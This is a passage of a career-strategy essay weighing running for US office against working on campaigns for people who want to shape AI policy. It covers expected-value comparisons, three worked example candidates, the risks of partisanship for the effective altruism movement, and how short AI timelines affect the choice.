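People can also do both. Someone who works on two campaigns before running will know how to hire a manager and read a budget, and will have met some local donors. A defeated candidate can bring a donor list and debate experience to someone else's campaign. Because candidates get so few attempts, starting with campaign work makes more sense than using a first run to learn the basics.

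### One run or five races

Suppose a woman could run once for office with a 10 per cent chance of winning. Alternatively, she could work on five campaigns and raise each candidate's win probability by 1 percentage point more than the person who would otherwise have had her job. If R is how much better she would be in office than her replacement, and H is how much better each of the five candidates would be than theirs, the expected benefits are

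running: 0.10 × R

campaign work: 5 × 0.01 × H = 0.05 × H

Running is better unless the candidates she helps are worth more than twice as much as she would be, relative to their replacements. The table again gives value in years of work by a good AI policy researcher.

| Situation | R | H | Benefit of running | Benefit of five races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She and the candidates are equally good and seek similar offices | 100 | 100 | 10 | 5 |
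| She would run for a state legislature but could help strong candidates for Congress | 40 | 200 | 4 | 10 |
| She would run for Congress, but a rival almost as good would win without her | 20 | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| She would be exceptional in Congress, and the candidates she could help are ordinary | 200 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The chances of winning are the same in every row, but the better path depends on how valuable the offices are and who would otherwise hold them. In the third row, her own merits hardly matter, because the voters would elect someone similar anyway. She would do more good by finding a race where a strong candidate faces a bad one.

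The probabilities matter as well. If her chance of winning were only 2 per cent, about the average for House candidates in 2022 who had never held office, running would be worth 2 years in the first row and campaign work would still be worth 5. On the other hand, five campaigns take longer than one. If her own campaign took 18 months and each of the others took eight, the five would take her 40 months. For campaign work to match running per month of campaigning, the candidates she helped would have to be worth about four and a half times as much as her, although winning would also commit her to years in office.

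Running can also do harm by splitting the vote. If there is a 5 per cent chance that her entry would make an ally lose, and that ally would be worth 80 years more than the eventual winner, that removes 4 of the 10 years in the first row. She should talk to the other candidates before announcing and be willing to withdraw.

She has a 90 per cent chance of losing if she runs, and about a 95 per cent chance of not changing who wins any of the five campaigns if she works on those instead. She would know whether she had won her own race, but would probably never find out whether her campaign work had decided someone else's. Some people find that uncertainty harder to live with than a clear defeat.

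### Three people and three cheap tests

The first person is a 30-year-old machine learning engineer who moved to her city two years ago. In Congress, she would know more about AI than almost any colleague, and her friends can afford to donate. But she has no local record, and voters would ask about her employer. If she isn't a US citizen, she can't run.

For her, the best test is a fundraising trial. She could choose a candidate she already supports, list 20 acquaintances and ask each by phone for $250 within one week. If eight agree, she has raised $2,000 and some evidence that people will give when she asks. If she keeps putting off the calls, she would probably hate running for Congress. The results also bear on campaign work. Neyman estimated that $85,000 given on launch day would raise Bores's chance of winning by a percentage point, so an engineer who can raise that much for others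 could help a strong candidate as much as the staff member does in one of the five races. She should probably start with a campaign's data or fundraising work, and build local ties if she still wants to run.

The second person is a 45-year-old state official who manages technology contracts and has lived in the same county for 20 years. He already knows how the legislature works, and local people can vouch for him. If a safe state seat opens and he is one of three evenly matched candidates, he has about a one in three chance of winning. If he instead worked on five campaigns and raised each candidate's chance by 1 percentage point, those candidates would have to do nearly seven times as much good in office as he would for the campaign work to match running. Running is probably his better path, as long as whoever would otherwise win the seat would be clearly worse on AI and Congress hasn't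 pre-empted the rules he wants to write.

His test is to ask ten local party officers, former legislators and donors, before anyone knows he is interested, whom they would support if the seat opened, and to notice whether any suggest him. He should also answer a question that Hooser (2023) puts to anyone thinking of running in *Campaigning 101 #3*: what is the worst thing someone will say about you? Hooser warns local candidates to expect personal attacks and mentions late rent as an example. The official can write down his answer, show it to his partner and a blunt friend, and see whether all three can live with reading it in a newspaper. He also needs to check whether state rules would make him resign or take leave.

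The third person is a recent graduate, aged 22. She is too young for the House, has little money to lose and can move at short notice, so campaign work suits her better for now. She can test this by volunteering for a month, perhaps for a candidate in the 2027 state elections. She should ask to try several jobs, including canvassing, and note whether the field director gives her more responsibility by the fourth week. Before the election, she should write down the vote share she expects her candidate to get. If her estimate is ten points too high, she shares the common overoptimism that Enos and Hersh measured and should practise forecasting before she advises anyone.

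After one or two campaigns, she could apply for a job in a legislator's office. *The US AI policy landscape*, a career guide, says that congressional staff jobs often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to quick promotion. It also warns that interns in Congress spend much of their time answering phones and won't specialise in AI, though they gain contacts and learn how policy is made.

Each of these tests takes a month at most and could save a year. A bad result can be misleading, because a weak candidate or a disorganised manager can make the work seem worse than it is. Someone who disliked one campaign but enjoyed talking to voters should probably try another before giving up.

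### Should people from effective altruism seek power at all?

After Carrick Flynn lost in Oregon in 2022, one writer in effective altruism argued that the movement should influence officials outside it instead of trying to win offices itself.

Part of the argument was that a new member of Congress can do little. In the most recent complete Congress, only 14 of 101 new representatives were the main sponsor of a bill that passed. The writer pointed out that two much larger groups of newcomers also failed to reach their central goals. The Tea Party Republicans did not repeal Obama's health care law, and the left-wing Democrats known as the Squad did not pass the Green New Deal.

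The writer's other main worry was that running many candidates would turn the movement into a faction of the Democratic Party, since only about 3 per cent of its people called themselves right-wing and most lived in districts where only a Democrat could win. Republicans would then be less willing to join the movement or work with it, and every opponent of its candidates would have a reason to attack it. Most political fights are about a few familiar questions, such as the level of taxes, so a group without enemies can make progress by proposing useful changes that neither party has a strong reason to resist. The writer thought the movement would lose this advantage if it ran candidates.

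The records of Wiener and Obernolte support running for office, since their typical replacements would probably have done less on AI. But Wiener had held office for more than a decade before he wrote SB 1047, and an advocacy group sponsored the bill. His record therefore also supports working from outside, since it shows how much outsiders can achieve with a capable official already in office. The strongest evidence for seeking office would be a seat whose likely winners had all refused to listen to outsiders.

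Another reply is that AI safety has gained organised opponents since 2022. Leading the Future would oppose strict AI rules whether or not anyone from effective altruism ran for office, so staying out of elections no longer avoids a fight. Officials who take advice on AI may also need help to survive industry attacks, which is a reason to work on campaigns. The worry about partisanship still holds. Republicans and Democrats don't yet reliably disagree about AI, and a large group of candidates from one movement, nearly all Democrats, could help to divide the parties on it.

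The writer did not object to individuals running or working on campaigns, and suggested congressional staff jobs as a neglected option. The objection is therefore a good reason not to recruit dozens of candidates through a movement's own network, but it hardly applies to the state official, whose supporters would mostly be neighbours and colleagues. The engineer is closer to Flynn's position. If most of her money and volunteers came from people in AI safety who lived elsewhere, she would have the same weakness and draw the same attention to the movement. One reader replied that the case for seeking office may be much stronger in some other countries, though an outsider in a system like Britain's would first have to win over a party.

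### If transformative AI is a few years away

Some people who expect AI to transform the world soon are drawn to electoral work because they can start quickly, but a new candidate may take office too late to help. Except through special elections to fill vacancies, nobody new can enter Congress before January 2029. Someone who expects the most important decisions by the end of 2028 therefore can't influence them by running for Congress in the next regular election or helping another newcomer do so.

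Someone who expects the key decisions on AI soon is better off working for a person already in power than running for office or joining a campaign. New members of Congress are hiring now. *The US AI policy landscape* suggests congressional staff roles to people who expect the key decisions within three to five years. It also argues that crises suddenly create opportunities for new policy, and that people need expertise and contacts beforehand to use them. When COVID-19 arrived, long-time specialists in biological threats became senior advisers almost overnight.

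If the key decisions come between 2029 and 2031, the 2028 elections matter a great deal. A House member elected that November would serve one term before January 2031, and new members usually need longer than that to get a good committee seat. Campaign workers can avoid part of this delay by helping officials who already have seniority and a record on AI. They could also join a presidential primary campaign in 2027. One more staff member would have little effect on who becomes president, but the work could lead to a job in the White House, which can respond to an AI emergency within hours.

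Short timelines can still favour running for someone who is ready now. In the earlier example, only two of the five campaigns might finish in time to matter. Campaign work would then be worth 0.02 × H, against 0.10 × R for running, so the candidates she helped would have to be five times as valuable in office as she would be for campaign work to match running. This applies only if she already has a 10 per cent chance of winning. Someone who would need six years of local work to reach that chance has no realistic run to compare with campaign work.

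The engineer's best option is therefore probably to advise an official or test models for the government, since building local ties would take too long. The state official should run in the next suitable election or help a stronger candidate, rather than spend years preparing. The graduate could apply to congressional offices after her first campaign instead of working on a second. If the three expect the main decisions in the late 2030s instead, the engineer has time to serve on a city council and the graduate to become a campaign manager.
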